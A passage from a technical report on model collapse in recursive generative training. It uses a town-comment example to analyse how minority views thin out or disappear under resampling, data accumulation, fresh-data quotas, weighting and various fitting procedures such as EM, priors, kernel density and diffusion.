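Seddik and colleagues had already studied the same recursion, but asked when all variety is gone. They defined total collapse as the point where one token has all the probability, and proved that the average time to reach it is at least of order n and at most of order n². In their simulations, it was close to the lower bound.

Bounds on total collapse, the end of the process, are little help in estimating when small views disappear. For two items, Suresh and colleagues use the earlier theorem to show that the chance of both still being present after k generations lies between 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)ᵏ and 2np(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, n = 1,000 and k = 10, the lower bound is 4% and the upper bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The recursion for g gives a chance of 82%.

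Each generation multiplies both bounds by 1 − 1/n. The expected probability that two randomly drawn items differ, a common measure of diversity that geneticists call heterozygosity, shrinks by the same factor. In samples of 1,000, this measure has fallen by less than 3% at generation 27, but a view that started with a count of 10 has an even chance of having disappeared by then.

Seddik and colleagues' theorem applies to the possible next tokens after one fixed context, so their n is the number of samples with that context. A large corpus with many contexts may have only a few samples for each. Seddik and colleagues point out that total collapse within a single context could then happen fairly quickly, even if it would take a very long time for the corpus as a whole.

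### Views missing from the first sample

All these figures start from a view's share of the original data set, but that data set may miss the view entirely. If a fraction p of the population holds the view and the data set is a random sample of n people, the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵐ, where m = np is the component count. That chance is 37% for a count of 1, 5% for 3 and 0.005% for 10.

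Drawing the first sample from a population adds a generation of drift, just as sampling from a model does. This hardly matters for a view with a count of 10. But if 100 views each have one supporter per 1,000 people, a sample of 1,000 will miss about 37 of them before anyone has trained a model. The town's researcher avoided this by fitting her first model to every comment.

This loss affects a model trained once on human data just as much, so recursion doesn't cause it. Experiments that measure survival relative to the first data set, including the one on Wikitext-2, cannot detect it.

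### Equal counts, equal risk

The binomial recursion works the same way whatever is being counted. Suppose the town now collects 1,000 comments per generation and the model records the frequency of every phrasing. One argument for closure, that children could walk to school safely, makes up 1% of the comments. Comments from a minority who want to charge cars for entry make up another 1%. Each starts with a count of 10, so each has an 18% chance of being gone within ten generations and a 50% chance of being gone by generation 27.

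Belonging to a popular view does not protect the safety argument, because an exact fit of categories transfers nothing from one phrasing to another. The number of phrasings used by those who favour a charge does not affect how their combined share behaves, because the total count for several categories is also binomial, with a weight equal to the sum of their weights.

Within a single chain, the equivalence holds exactly for items of equal weight. Between chains with different sample sizes, it's approximate and works only while the weights are small and few generations have passed. For example, a view with a count of 10 eventually disappears in 90% of chains if n is 100 and in 99% if n is 1,000.

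A minority view and a single phrasing of the majority view can face the same risk of disappearing, but losing the minority view does more damage. Suppose eight phrasings of the majority view have a count of 10 each. By generation 27, about four of them will have disappeared on average, but the chance that all eight have disappeared is 0.4%. The minority view has a 50% chance of having disappeared by then, along with every argument for it.

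A small view usually loses most of its phrasings before it vanishes. With exact counting, it vanishes when the last phrasing is lost. If those who favour a charge begin with eight equally common arguments, each argument has a count of only 1.25. In chains where the view is still present after ten generations, an average of fewer than two of the eight arguments remain.

### What can come back

The equivalence assumes that the model treats phrasings as unrelated categories, but a smooth component does not. In the earlier example of tone scores, if this generation's sample contains no very angry comments, the next one still may, because a Gaussian fitted to the other comments gives some probability to angrier ones. A missing phrasing can therefore return while similar ones remain, though this happens less and less often as the component's spread shrinks.

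A component with weight zero has no points left to fit, so it has no such neighbours. The tails of other components may extend into its old region, but they produce only extreme versions of their own views there. For example, a furious supporter of closure may sound like an opponent without making any of the opponents' arguments.

In text, shared words can also bring back a lost phrase. The n-gram models that Riis studied fall back on a shorter context when they have no record of the full one. If a three-word phrase has vanished but its last two words still occur together, such a model may be able to rebuild it. A word that has disappeared completely can't return this way.

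Falling back also makes the text more generic. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction for ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. Rare three-word contexts vanished, and the model relied increasingly on shorter ones. Riis concludes that the longer context needed to regenerate a phrase often disappears first, while the individual words survive.

Gilestro ran several kinds of neural network through the same loop and compared them with exact drift. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items that were not in their training data, and they collapsed more slowly than exact drift would. Gilestro reproduced this by adding a small rate of mutation to the exact model. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. It was trained on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and within fifteen generations it produced only one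 kind.

The sequence generators can give some probability to an item absent from the training sample, and in principle this applies to a whole view as well as to a phrasing. But that probability comes from the network's general tendency to smooth, and may not match the item's original share. Gilestro found that counting the surviving rare items made such networks look better preserved than they were, because a network can keep every item and still have the proportions wrong. If a view held by 1% of the town vanished from the sample and came back this way, its new share would not indicate how many residents hold it.

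## Which loss comes first: sample size and retained real data

A model of the town's comments can lose variation within views and lose whole views in the same run. Suppose each generation draws 1,000 comments. Of the originals, 900 favour closing the centre to cars, 90 oppose it and 10 want to charge cars for entry. Each comment is labelled with its view, and the tone scores within each view follow a Gaussian with variance 1. The model sets each view's weight to its share of the labels and fits the mean and variance of tone separately for each view. In the replace regime, the next generation trains only on this model's comments.

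### Three views in one model

The figures in the table come from a calculation made for this report, not from an experiment. The calculation combines two recursions that Suresh and colleagues published for separate models. One is the binomial step for a weight, and the other is the chi-squared step for a variance with the n − 1 divisor. "Typical" means the median over many chains.

| View | Count | Typical variance halves (generation) | Even chance of having disappeared (generation) | Typical variance at generation 27 |
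|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge cars | 10 | 6 | 27 | 5% |
| Oppose closure | 90 | 62 | 280 | 74% |
| Favour closure | 900 | 620 | never | 97% |

The smallest view loses half its variance within six generations and has a 50% chance of disappearing by generation 27. By then the largest view has lost about 3% of its variance. Its chance of disappearing never reaches 50%, because it ends up filling the whole sample in 90% of chains.

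Most of this order follows from two rules of thumb. A view with count m loses half its typical variance in about 0.69m generations, and if its weight is small, it has an even chance of disappearing within about 2.9m generations. A small view therefore loses half its typical variance roughly four times sooner than it reaches an even chance of disappearing, whatever its count. Similarly, if one view is more than about four times as large as another, the smaller one will probably disappear before the larger one has lost half its variance.

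Maximum likelihood divides by m instead of m − 1, which cuts the variance halving times to about 3, 31 and 310 generations. The order stays the same, but the supporters' variance now halves only about 30 generations after generation 280, when the opponents have an even chance of having disappeared.

For a single view, whether thinning or disappearance comes first depends more on the choice of milestones. The charging view's typical variance halves at generation 6, and by generation 7 the view already has almost a 10% chance of having disappeared. An analyst who won't accept a 10% risk of losing a view would therefore treat the two losses as nearly simultaneous.

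The calculation holds each count at its starting value when working out the variance, although counts change from one generation to the next. A view that is disappearing has a falling count, so it thins faster than the table suggests. Once only one of its comments is left, maximum likelihood gives the view a variance of zero, and every later comment in favour of charging has the same tone. In chains where the view survives, its count has usually grown, so it thins more slowly.

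The approximation works well at first for the largest view. After 27 generations, chance has moved its weight by about five percentage points in a typical chain, which barely changes its rate of thinning. By generation 620, the weights have moved so far that the figure is only a rough guide. The figure of 280 for the opponents comes from the continuous approximation used in population genetics, because their weight of 0.09 is a little too large for the rare-item formula, which would give about 260.

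### Variance and the number of phrasings

The largest view's 3% loss of variance measures the change in its tone and is a poor guide to how many phrasings it keeps. Suppose its 900 comments use five common phrasings, 90 times each, and 45 rare ones, 10 times each. Equal counts mean an equal risk of disappearing, so about half of the 45 rare phrasings will be gone by generation 27, leaving the view with 27 or 28 of its original 50.

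The loss hardly shows in a measure that gives more weight to common phrasings. Two randomly chosen comments in favour of closure use different phrasings 94% of the time at the start, and an expected 92% of the time after 27 generations.

Whether the small view disappears before the large one thins depends on the measure of thinning. If thinning means a fall in variance, or in the chance that two comments differ, the small view disappears well before the large one thins. If it means the loss of rare phrasings, the two happen together.

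### Larger samples

If the town collects 10,000 comments per generation with the same weights, every count is ten times as large and nearly every time in the table is about ten times as long, but the losses occur in the same order. With a million comments, the charging view has a count of 10,000. Its typical variance then takes about 6,900 generations to halve, and its chance of having disappeared reaches 50% after about 29,000. Sampling alone therefore poses little danger to a view that makes up 1% of a corpus this large.

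But a larger sample does not lower the count at which a view is at risk. Over ten generations, a view typically loses half its variance if its count is 15 or less, and has at least an even chance of disappearing if its count is 4 or less. A count of 4 is a weight of 0.4% in a sample of 1,000 and 0.0004% in a sample of a million. If the population holds many progressively smaller views, a larger sample protects the views that a smaller sample would have included, but also brings in rarer ones with counts of only one or two. The model may still lose about as many views, although each lost view holds a smaller share of the population.

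### Keeping the original data

The times above assume that the researcher throws away the original comments. In the accumulate regime she keeps them, together with every comment generated since. For a single Gaussian with m samples per generation, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance then settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

E[σₜ²] → σ₀² · sin(π/√m) / (π/√m).

If each view contributes a constant number of comments per generation, the fraction is about 0.84 for 10 comments, 0.98 for 90 and 0.998 for 900. Under the replace regime with maximum likelihood, the expected variance goes to zero in all three cases.

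The limit exists because each new batch affects the fit less than the one before. The original data form the first batch, and the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the pool at the i-th fit. Its sampling noise therefore adds i² times less variance to the fitted mean than it would if the batch were fitted alone, and the fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(m·i²). By Euler's infinite product for the sine, these factors multiply to give the sine formula. For large m, the total loss is about 1.64/m, because the 1/i² terms sum to π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

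This derivation divides by the number of items at every fit. Kazdan and colleagues divide by one less than that number, and the same recursion then gives about 0.94 instead of 0.84 for a count of 10, so the published formula is slightly pessimistic for small views. The formula also gives an average, and with ten comments per generation, chance at the refits still moves the final variance up or down by roughly a third of its original value in a typical chain.

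*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* gives a simpler bound that holds for generated batches of any size. When a model is fitted to an accumulating pool that began with m real items, its expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/m times the original variance. For the charging view, this minimum is 80% of the original.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same constant in linear regression. After k fits, the expected test error is k times that of the first fit with replacement, but at most π²/6 times with accumulation. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), Dey and Donoho credit Awan and Cai with observing that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data. This matches replacement after one extra fit, whereas accumulation gives 1.25 times the variance. He, Xu and Cheng report in *Recursive Learning Without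 Collapse* (2025) that Dey and Donoho proved accumulation works for the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes Gaussians and category frequencies.

The ten original comments in favour of charging stay in the pool permanently, so the view's weight can never reach zero. Each new batch adds only 1/i² as much variance to the weight as it would under replacement. The weight therefore settles in each chain, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points across chains. Each phrasing in the original sample also keeps a positive frequency.

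A view with a single original comment can still become very rare. There is about a 5% chance that none of the first ten generated batches includes it. If that happens, its share falls from one in 1,000 to one in 11,000. Accumulation also can't recover views that the original sample missed.

When Kazdan and colleagues trained each model on a fixed-size subsample of the pool, test losses rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and they usually levelled off. The pattern held in five settings, including language models trained on children's stories. Subsampling adds a second round of sampling noise to a view's weight, roughly doubling the variance each batch contributes. One model may miss a view that has only one original comment, but a later model can pick it up from the pool.

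Accumulation both keeps old data and increases the sample size. To separate these effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models on purely synthetic data sets that grew at the same rate as the accumulating pool. Performance still deteriorated, but more slowly than with data sets of fixed size. In their regression model, the error in this case grows with the logarithm of the number of fits. Larger samples therefore slow the damage, but limiting it requires keeping old data.

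The image experiments are less reassuring. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, the error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. They also cite earlier work in which a different architecture, trained on a much smaller data set, deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. The recursion includes only sampling noise, but a neural network adds fitting errors, which need not shrink as the pool grows.

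Stable test loss is also weak evidence that small views survive. If the charging view fell from 1% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, the model's average loss on real comments would rise by only about 0.014 nats per comment. Spread over a 50-word comment, that increase would be too small to see in plots like those in either paper. These experiments show that accumulation protects average performance, but only the counting argument shows that it protects small views.

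### A fixed share of fresh data

The researcher may instead discard old comments but collect new ones. Suppose a share a of each training set comes from the town's residents and the rest from the previous model. If the charging view has weight q in the model and p in the town, its expected weight in the next training set is (1 − a)q + ap. This is Sewall Wright's model of a small population that receives migrants from a large one, with real comments as the migrants.

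Each generation receives an average of n·a·p fresh comments in favour of charging. Each fresh comment starts a line of copies that lasts an average of 8.2 generations before dying out if a is 1%, and 4.0 if a is 10%. The number of lines present at any time is approximately Poisson, with a mean of n·a·p times the average lifetime of a line. The view is absent only when there are no lines. The table applies this to the charging view, with n = 1,000 and p = 0.01. Its last column gives the long-run average variance of tone under maximum likelihood if the view contributes ten comments to every training set. These figures are also an original calculation from the binomial and Gaussian recursions.

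| Fresh share a | Fresh comments for charging per generation (n·a·p) | Generations without the view | Average variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 7% | 47% |
| 10% | 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 30% | 3 | under 0.1% | 82% |

The long-run average weight is 1% in every row. With 1% fresh data, however, that average combines long absences with periods when the view is overrepresented. The view never disappears permanently, but the next fresh comment expressing it may take ten generations to arrive.

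The number of fresh examples also determines how much a view thins. When a is small, a view keeps on average about 2x/(1 + 2x) of its variance, where x = n·a·p is the average number of fresh examples it receives per generation. With 1% fresh data, the opponents of closure receive 0.9 fresh comments per generation and keep 64% of their variance. The charging view keeps almost the same share with 10% fresh data and one fresh comment per generation.

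A small quota of fresh data therefore prevents long absences more easily than it prevents thinning. One fresh example per generation is enough to keep a view present almost all the time, but the view still loses about a third of its variance.

The relevant quantity, n·a·p, is a number of examples, not a percentage of the training set. If the researcher doubles the training set by adding synthetic comments and collects the same number of real ones, n doubles, a halves and n·a·p stays the same. The extra synthetic comments do not displace the small view, because on average they contain it in the same proportion as the model does.

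Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mixtures with different amounts of real and synthetic data. The number of real examples, suitably transformed, explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the real share explained 34%. Both effects were statistically significant. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. These results support the rule only indirectly, because the experiment covers one round of training and measures average loss.

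*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* also trains each model on fixed quotas of fresh real data and output from its immediate parent. It uses measurements of a single generation to calculate the probability that a rare group fails within a set number of generations, rather than a long-run average. This suits a developer who plans only a few rounds, because training takes many generations to reach the averages in the table when a is small.

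Reusing the same original comments in every round gives a different guarantee. Seddik and colleagues studied this case for token frequencies and concluded that the amount of synthetic data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data to keep the model close to its first version. Under the counting recursion, an individual view seems to need a much smaller proportion of real data. If every training set contains the N original comments and any number of synthetic ones from the latest model, the variance of a view's weight around its original share q never exceeds q(1 − q)/(2N). For the charging view with N = 1,000, this limits the standard deviation to 0.22 percentage points. If the originals make up half of each training set, the view's weight also can't fall below 0.5%.

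### When the fresh share shrinks

On the web, real comments keep arriving, but synthetic ones may arrive faster. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* considers this case for a single Gaussian. All data accumulate, each new batch mixes real and generated items, and the fitting procedure can't tell them apart. If batch t has a real share rₜ and makes up a fraction bₜ of the pool once it has joined, the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

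r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + r₃b₃ + … = ∞.

Each term is the share of the enlarged pool that consists of newly added real data. With batches of constant size, bₜ is roughly 1/t, so any fixed share of real data in each batch satisfies the condition, however small. A share that shrinks toward zero can also satisfy it. If the share falls as 1/ln(t + 2), it is 22% at generation 100 and 11% at generation 10,000, and the model still converges. If it falls as 1/√t, it is 10% and 1% at those generations, and the model doesn't converge.

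Failing the condition has much milder effects than collapse under the replace regime. The model settles near the truth without reaching it, and the lower bound of 1 − 2/m on its expected variance still holds. A view in this state has lost very little of its spread, although the paper calls the outcome collapse.

The criterion is for a single Gaussian, but the argument for its mean also applies to a component's weight. A weight is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for the view's comments and 0 for all others, and its error follows the same recursion. The charging view's weight therefore converges to 1% under the same condition, even if the first sample included none of its comments.

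Convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with real data alone. Above one half, convergence slows as the synthetic share grows. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data if each batch is 90% synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is.

The error can also rise before it falls. In the paper's example, which starts with 20 real items and uses batches of ten, the error rises by 25% if each batch is 90% synthetic and by 62% if each is 99% synthetic. With no fresh data, it rises by 74% and stays there. Over a realistic number of generations, the amount of real data therefore matters more than whether the infinite sum diverges.

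The paper also reports an experiment that repeatedly trained an image generator on pools with different synthetic shares. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever the batches included some real images. It never did so without them, though it did not deteriorate without limit. With a large synthetic share, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. The experiment measured average quality across all kinds of image, so the quality of a rare kind could have changed differently.

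### Weighting real against synthetic data

If the researcher can tell real comments from synthetic ones, she can give them different weights in the fit. He and colleagues analysed this for a procedure that collects n new real items in each round, adds synthetic items from the previous model and discards everything older. Let w be the total weight on the real items and k the number of real items per synthetic one. The long-run error of the mean is smallest when

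w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2.

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The squared error is then 61.8% of what the fresh data alone would give. Synthetic data help because they carry information from earlier real batches that the researcher no longer has.

Pooling real and synthetic items without distinguishing them is never optimal, but with equal amounts of each the difference is small. Pooling gives an error of 67% of the fresh-data figure, and the best weighting gives 62%. If synthetic items outnumber real ones by ten to one, pooling gives 52% and the best weighting 27%. At a hundred to one, the figures are 50% and about 10%.

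He and colleagues also found a minimum weight for the variance. If w is at or below 1 − √((s − 1)/(s + 1)), where s is the number of synthetic items, the expected squared error of the fitted variance grows without limit. This threshold is close to 1/s. It is 9.5% for a view with ten synthetic comments and 0.1% for one with 900, so a weight that is safe for the common view may be too low for the rare one.

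He et al. also call this collapse, but here the error grows because a few chains develop an enormous spread, not because of thinning. The fitted variance always includes w times the variance of the fresh sample, so it can't shrink to zero.

The scheme depends on labels that may not exist. He and colleagues expect watermarks and statistical detectors to supply them, while *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* regards reliably separating real from synthetic data as unrealistic. Even so, in that paper's example, with batches 90% to 95% synthetic and a pool of a million items, using a perfect detector to discard the synthetic items would improve accuracy as much as multiplying the effective sample size by about a thousand.

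He et al. discard old data partly because privacy laws may limit how long a company can keep them. Discarding old data adds more error than imperfect weighting does. With 1,000 fresh and 1,000 synthetic comments per round and the best fixed weight, the charging view's estimated share keeps varying around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points. If the town could keep its real comments for ten rounds and used only those, the standard deviation would be 0.1 percentage points.

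## How the fitting procedure changes the outcome

So far the researcher has known which view each comment expresses and has estimated a separate weight and variance for every view. Many models have fewer free parameters, and most are fitted without labels. Both differences affect which losses can happen and how soon.

### Fixing or sharing parameters

Suppose she fixes the three views' weights at 90%, 9% and 1% and re-estimates only the means and variances. Each view then keeps its full weight in the next model, however few of its comments appeared in the last sample, so every view can thin but none can disappear. Suresh and colleagues studied this case with two equal camps. If she instead fixes the means and variances and re-estimates the weights, views can disappear but can't thin.

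She could also let all the views share one variance. To estimate it, she adds up every comment's squared deviation from its view's mean and divides by n − K, where K is the number of views. All 1,000 comments contribute, so even the smallest view thins as slowly as one with nearly 1,000 comments would, although its weight still depends on its own ten comments.

The table compares the four cases for the charging view from the previous section, which starts with ten comments in 1,000 under the replace regime.

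| What each fit estimates | Mechanism | Charging view at generation 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variances, weights fixed | The view's own comments set its variance; its weight resets every generation | Present, with under 5% of its typical variance |
| Weights, variances fixed | Chance moves the weights and nothing else | 50% chance of having disappeared; variance unchanged |
| Weights and one shared variance | All n comments set the variance; the view's own comments set its weight | 50% chance of having disappeared; 97% of typical variance |
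| Weights and separate variances | The view's own comments set both | 50% chance of having disappeared; about 5% of typical variance |

The slow thinning in the third row depends on the divisor used to estimate the variance. Maximum likelihood divides by n instead of n − K, which underestimates the variance, and this bias grows with the number of views. With three views, the shared variance still takes about 170 generations to halve. With 100 views of ten comments each, it halves in about seven, compared with more than 600 with the corrected divisor. Separate variances would halve in about three, so sharing a variance among many small views helps little unless she also corrects the bias.

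Fitting a shared variance also removes real differences between views in how much they vary. If the charging view began with a quarter of the other views' variance, the first fit would give it nearly as much variance as the others.

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated three models, each a mixture of two components with means fixed at −5 and 5 and variances fixed at 1. The models began with different weights. At each of 200 steps, every model added three points to a common pool and updated its weights from a random half of the pool. In five runs, the three models' weights moved towards one another. This agreement is little evidence of whether small components survive, since three models can agree on weights of 95% and 5% as easily as on equal weights. The pool also keeps points from earlier steps, which slows drift, and if a weight falls to zero or below, the procedure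 resets it to a preset threshold.

### Fitting without labels

The standard way to fit a mixture to unlabelled data is expectation–maximisation, or EM, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current parameters and calculates, for each comment x, the probability that it came from component k:

rₖ(x) = pₖfₖ(x) / (p₁f₁(x) + … + p_K f_K(x)).

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional memberships. A component's new weight is its average membership over all comments, and its new mean and variance are averages weighted by membership. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

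Suppose supporters of closure have mean 0 and weight 0.9, opponents have mean 2 and weight 0.1, and both have variance 1. A comment at the opponents' mean counts as only 45% opposed, because there are so many supporters that many of their comments also fall that far out. If the means are 4 apart instead, a comment at the opponents' mean counts as 99.7% opposed.

Weights drift faster when it is uncertain which view each comment belongs to. Even if the researcher knew both means and variances, her maximum-likelihood estimate of the opponents' weight would have 2.4 times the variance it would have with labelled comments. With the means 4 apart, the variance would be only about 11% higher. A small view close to a large one is therefore at greater risk of disappearing than one would expect from its component count.

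Stopping EM early lowers the weight's variance instead. If each fit starts from the previous generation's parameters and takes a single step, the variance is about 0.4 times the labelled figure, or a sixth of what a complete fit gives. The new model then keeps part of the old one. EM also gives every component some share of every comment, so a positive weight can get close to zero but can't reach it except through rounding.

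### Merging, single-comment components and pruning

When two components overlap heavily, their memberships vary little from comment to comment. The maximisation step then averages nearly the same comments for both, so their means move closer together. A sample that happens to look more like one bell curve than usual is enough to start this. The next sample comes from the blurred fit, so it contains less evidence of two peaks than the last one.

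EM still returns two components after they merge, each with a positive weight, so counting components would not reveal the loss. A later sample may have two peaks by chance, and EM may then separate the components again. But the new components need not match the old positions, and they might divide angry comments from mild ones instead of opponents from supporters.

If the model has too few components from the start, merging happens in one generation. Shumailov and colleagues point out that, without sampling error, a limited model introduces error only once, because later models can reproduce its output exactly.

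Giving each component its own variance also leaves the likelihood without a maximum. If a component is centred exactly on one comment, the density at that comment rises without limit as the component's variance shrinks, while the other components still cover the remaining comments. EM can therefore settle on a component that covers a single comment. A component with ten comments is more vulnerable to this than one with 900, because fewer other comments keep its variance from shrinking. A shared variance prevents the problem, because shrinking it would bring the density at all the other comments close to zero.

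A component that has shrunk to one comment repeats it word for word. It then behaves like a phrasing with a count of 1, which has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next sample.

Software commonly guards against this by setting a minimum variance or adding a small constant to every variance. A minimum stops the thinning only when it is nearly complete. An added constant c leaves large views with more variance than small ones. Under maximum likelihood, a view that contributes m comments per generation loses 1/m of its expected variance each generation and gains c, so its average variance settles at m·c. With c = 0.001, the average is 0.9 for supporters and 0.01 for the charging view.

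Many procedures also prune components whose weight falls below a threshold. If the researcher deletes views below 1%, the charging view has a 46% chance of being deleted in the first generation, whereas sampling alone would remove it less than once in 10,000 runs. A threshold of 0.5% lowers the chance of deletion to 3%, but the view faces the risk again in every generation. Without pruning, a view that fell to four comments might have recovered.

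The researcher may not know how many components to fit. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, chooses the number that maximises

log-likelihood − (q/2) ln n,

where q is the number of free parameters. One more component adds a weight, a mean and a variance, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln n, which is 10.4 for 1,000 comments.

A sample might contain 990 supporters of closure and ten people who want a charge, with variance 1 in both groups. If the group means are 4 apart, adding a second component raises the log-likelihood by about 26 on average, and BIC usually keeps it. If they are 2 apart, the gain is less than 1, and BIC almost always selects one broad curve. The charging view is then merged into the majority, even though all ten of its comments were in the sample.

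Under BIC, a view with a given count is much more likely to disappear when the sample is larger, whereas under exact counting, views with equal counts had nearly equal risks. For ten comments in a million, with the means still 4 apart, the gain is only about 4 and the penalty is 20.7.

### The first recursive mixture experiment

In the two-cluster experiment described in the first section, Shumailov and colleagues refitted an unlabelled mixture to 1,000 points in each generation. They plotted the fits and each fit's distance from the original mixture, but did not give component weights in their discussion.

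Under the labelled theory, a cluster that began with 500 points and varied in one dimension would typically keep about 82% of its variance at generation 50, and its weight would have moved by around 11 percentage points. By this rough standard, two such clusters should still resemble the originals. Shumailov and colleagues found that the fitted distribution had changed completely by then, so fitting without labels probably added to the damage, though one plotted run can't establish how much.

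The labelled theory also predicts severe loss by generation 2,000, with an 80% chance that one cluster has disappeared and a typical variance below 2% of the original. The near-zero variance in the plot is good evidence of thinning, but it does not show whether clusters also disappeared or merged, as the first section explains.

*ForTIFAI* also reports rapid collapse in recursively fitted mixtures, and delays it by discarding the most likely 20% of points before each refit. For a single Gaussian, this removes the most central points and leaves the rest with a variance about 24% above the original, while sampling 1,000 points lowers the expected variance by only 0.1%. A view's weight grows by a quarter in each generation where none of its comments are discarded. Corrections this large could push spreads and weights well above their original values.

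### Priors and iterated learning

A Bayesian fit combines the sample with a prior, a distribution over parameter values chosen in advance. The usual prior for weights is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like adding imaginary comments. If the researcher adds a of them to each of K views, the average weight she should assign to a view with c real comments is

(c + a) / (n + Ka).

With 1,000 comments, three views and a = 1, a view missing from the sample gets a weight of 1/1,003. The next sample then has a 63% chance of including it, so a view that disappears can always return.

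A share Ka/(n + Ka) of the next sample comes from the prior, and the rest copies the last sample. The share from the prior corresponds to mutation in genetics. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as Alleles*, proved that when Bayesian learners pass on the frequencies of competing words, the process is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift.

The prior brings a view back, but at the share the prior assigns to it. If the researcher adds the same number of imaginary comments for each view, each view's average weight moves towards one third, whatever its original share. If the researcher instead divides ten imaginary comments in the original proportions, the charging view gets a tenth of a comment and its average weight stays at 1%. That is almost the same as collecting 1% fresh data, so the view would still be missing from about 44% of samples.

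In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech. They proved that if every learner picks a language at random according to its posterior probability (its probability given the prior and the data), the chain converges to the prior, and the first speaker's language eventually has no influence. If learners always pick the most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data passed on, and the chain amounts to a variant of expectation-maximization (EM).

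The choice of estimate also matters for sparse priors, which have a below 1 and favour weights near zero. Using the average weight still adds a to each view's comment count. Using the most probable weight, (c + a − 1)/(n + K(a − 1)), subtracts 1 − a from each count and removes any view left with nothing. A common version subtracts half a comment for each parameter of a component. Each view here has two parameters, a mean and a variance, so it loses one comment. The charging view then has an even chance of disappearing within about seven generations instead of 27.

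Wang and colleagues used a mild form of this subtraction. In their two-component simulation, it removes the equivalent of a quarter of a data point from each component at every update, which favours the larger component. Their threshold stops the subtraction from pruning the smaller one.

A prior on the variance can stop thinning. If it carries the weight of ν imaginary observations with variance s₀², the new estimate is

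(ν·s₀² + S) / (ν + m − 1),

where S is the sum of squared deviations among the view's m comments. With ν = 2, the charging view's variance can never fall below 2/11, or 18%, of s₀². For the largest view, this minimum is about 0.2%. Unlike an added constant, the prior therefore protects small views most.

But small views also lose their original spread fastest. The expected gap between a view's variance and s₀² shrinks by 18% per generation for a view with ten comments and by 0.2% for one with 900. If the charging view was originally more uniform than the others and the researcher bases s₀² on the whole town, the view's tone will become more varied than it was at first. Its comments would still be present and diverse, but much of that diversity would come from the prior.

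### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation does without components. It places a small bell curve, or kernel, on every data point and averages the curves. The kernel's standard deviation h is called the bandwidth. To draw from the fitted distribution, the researcher picks an old comment at random and adds noise with variance h². The expected variance of a whole sample therefore changes from v to

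(1 − 1/n)v + h².

The loss from sampling is usually much smaller than the gain from the noise, so views widen instead of thinning. Take two equal camps with means −2 and 2, variance 1 and 1,000 comments in total. A standard rule of thumb sets the noise variance h² at about 7% of the total variance, so the total grows by about 7% per generation. The camps' means stay in place on average, and almost all the growth goes into the variance within each camp. Two equal Gaussians have separate peaks only while their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In this example, the peaks merge in the seventh generation.

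Choosing old comments at random still lets small groups die out. The line of the ten comments in favour of charging ends if no new comment descends from them, and the chance of this happening within ten generations is 18%, the same as with exact counting. Noise may later move comments from other views into the same range of scores, but those comments come from people who took another position. A density plot would show the gap closing, which could make it look as if the lost view had come back.

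When h = 0, the procedure only copies old comments, so each comment drifts as a separate item. At intermediate bandwidths, drift removes some lines and noise blurs the rest.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are the step-by-step generators from the first section, whose samples keep some noise because the process stops slightly early, at time t₀. Practical samplers do this because the last steps are numerically unstable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* calculates the effect on a Gaussian mixture exactly. Each round multiplies every component's mean by e^(−t₀/2) and changes its variance from s² to

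e^(−t₀)·s² + 1 − e^(−t₀).

The means therefore move towards zero and the variances towards 1. After ten rounds with t₀ = 0.1, a component with variance 4 has thinned to a variance of about 2.1, and one with variance 0.04 has widened to about 0.65.

The component weights never change in this calculation, but it assumes perfect learning from unlimited samples, which rules out disappearance in advance. The result is therefore not evidence that diffusion models preserve small views.

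A small component can still lose its peak early. In the first section's example, with equal components at −3 and 3, the two peaks lasted 21 rounds. Under the general condition for two peaks, a component with weight 0.1 keeps its peak for 11 rounds, and one with weight 0.01 keeps it for seven. From the eighth round, the 1% component only thickens the majority's tail, though it still supplies 1% of the samples.

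Fresh data stop the blurring from continuing indefinitely. The paper proves that if each training set contains a share α of real data, the model converges to a fixed mixture of smoothed copies of the original distribution, in which the copy smoothed r times has weight α(1 − α)^(r−1). In the equal-weight example, copies that still have two peaks make up 89% of the long-run output with 10% fresh data, but only 19% with 1% fresh data.

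The same paper shows that fine structure shrinks more than coarse structure. It divides the distribution into features of increasing degree. Degree 1 corresponds to the mean, and higher degrees correspond to details such as tails and multiple peaks. With 10% fresh data and t₀ = 0.1, a degree-1 feature keeps 66% of its original size in the long run, while a degree-4 feature keeps 31%.

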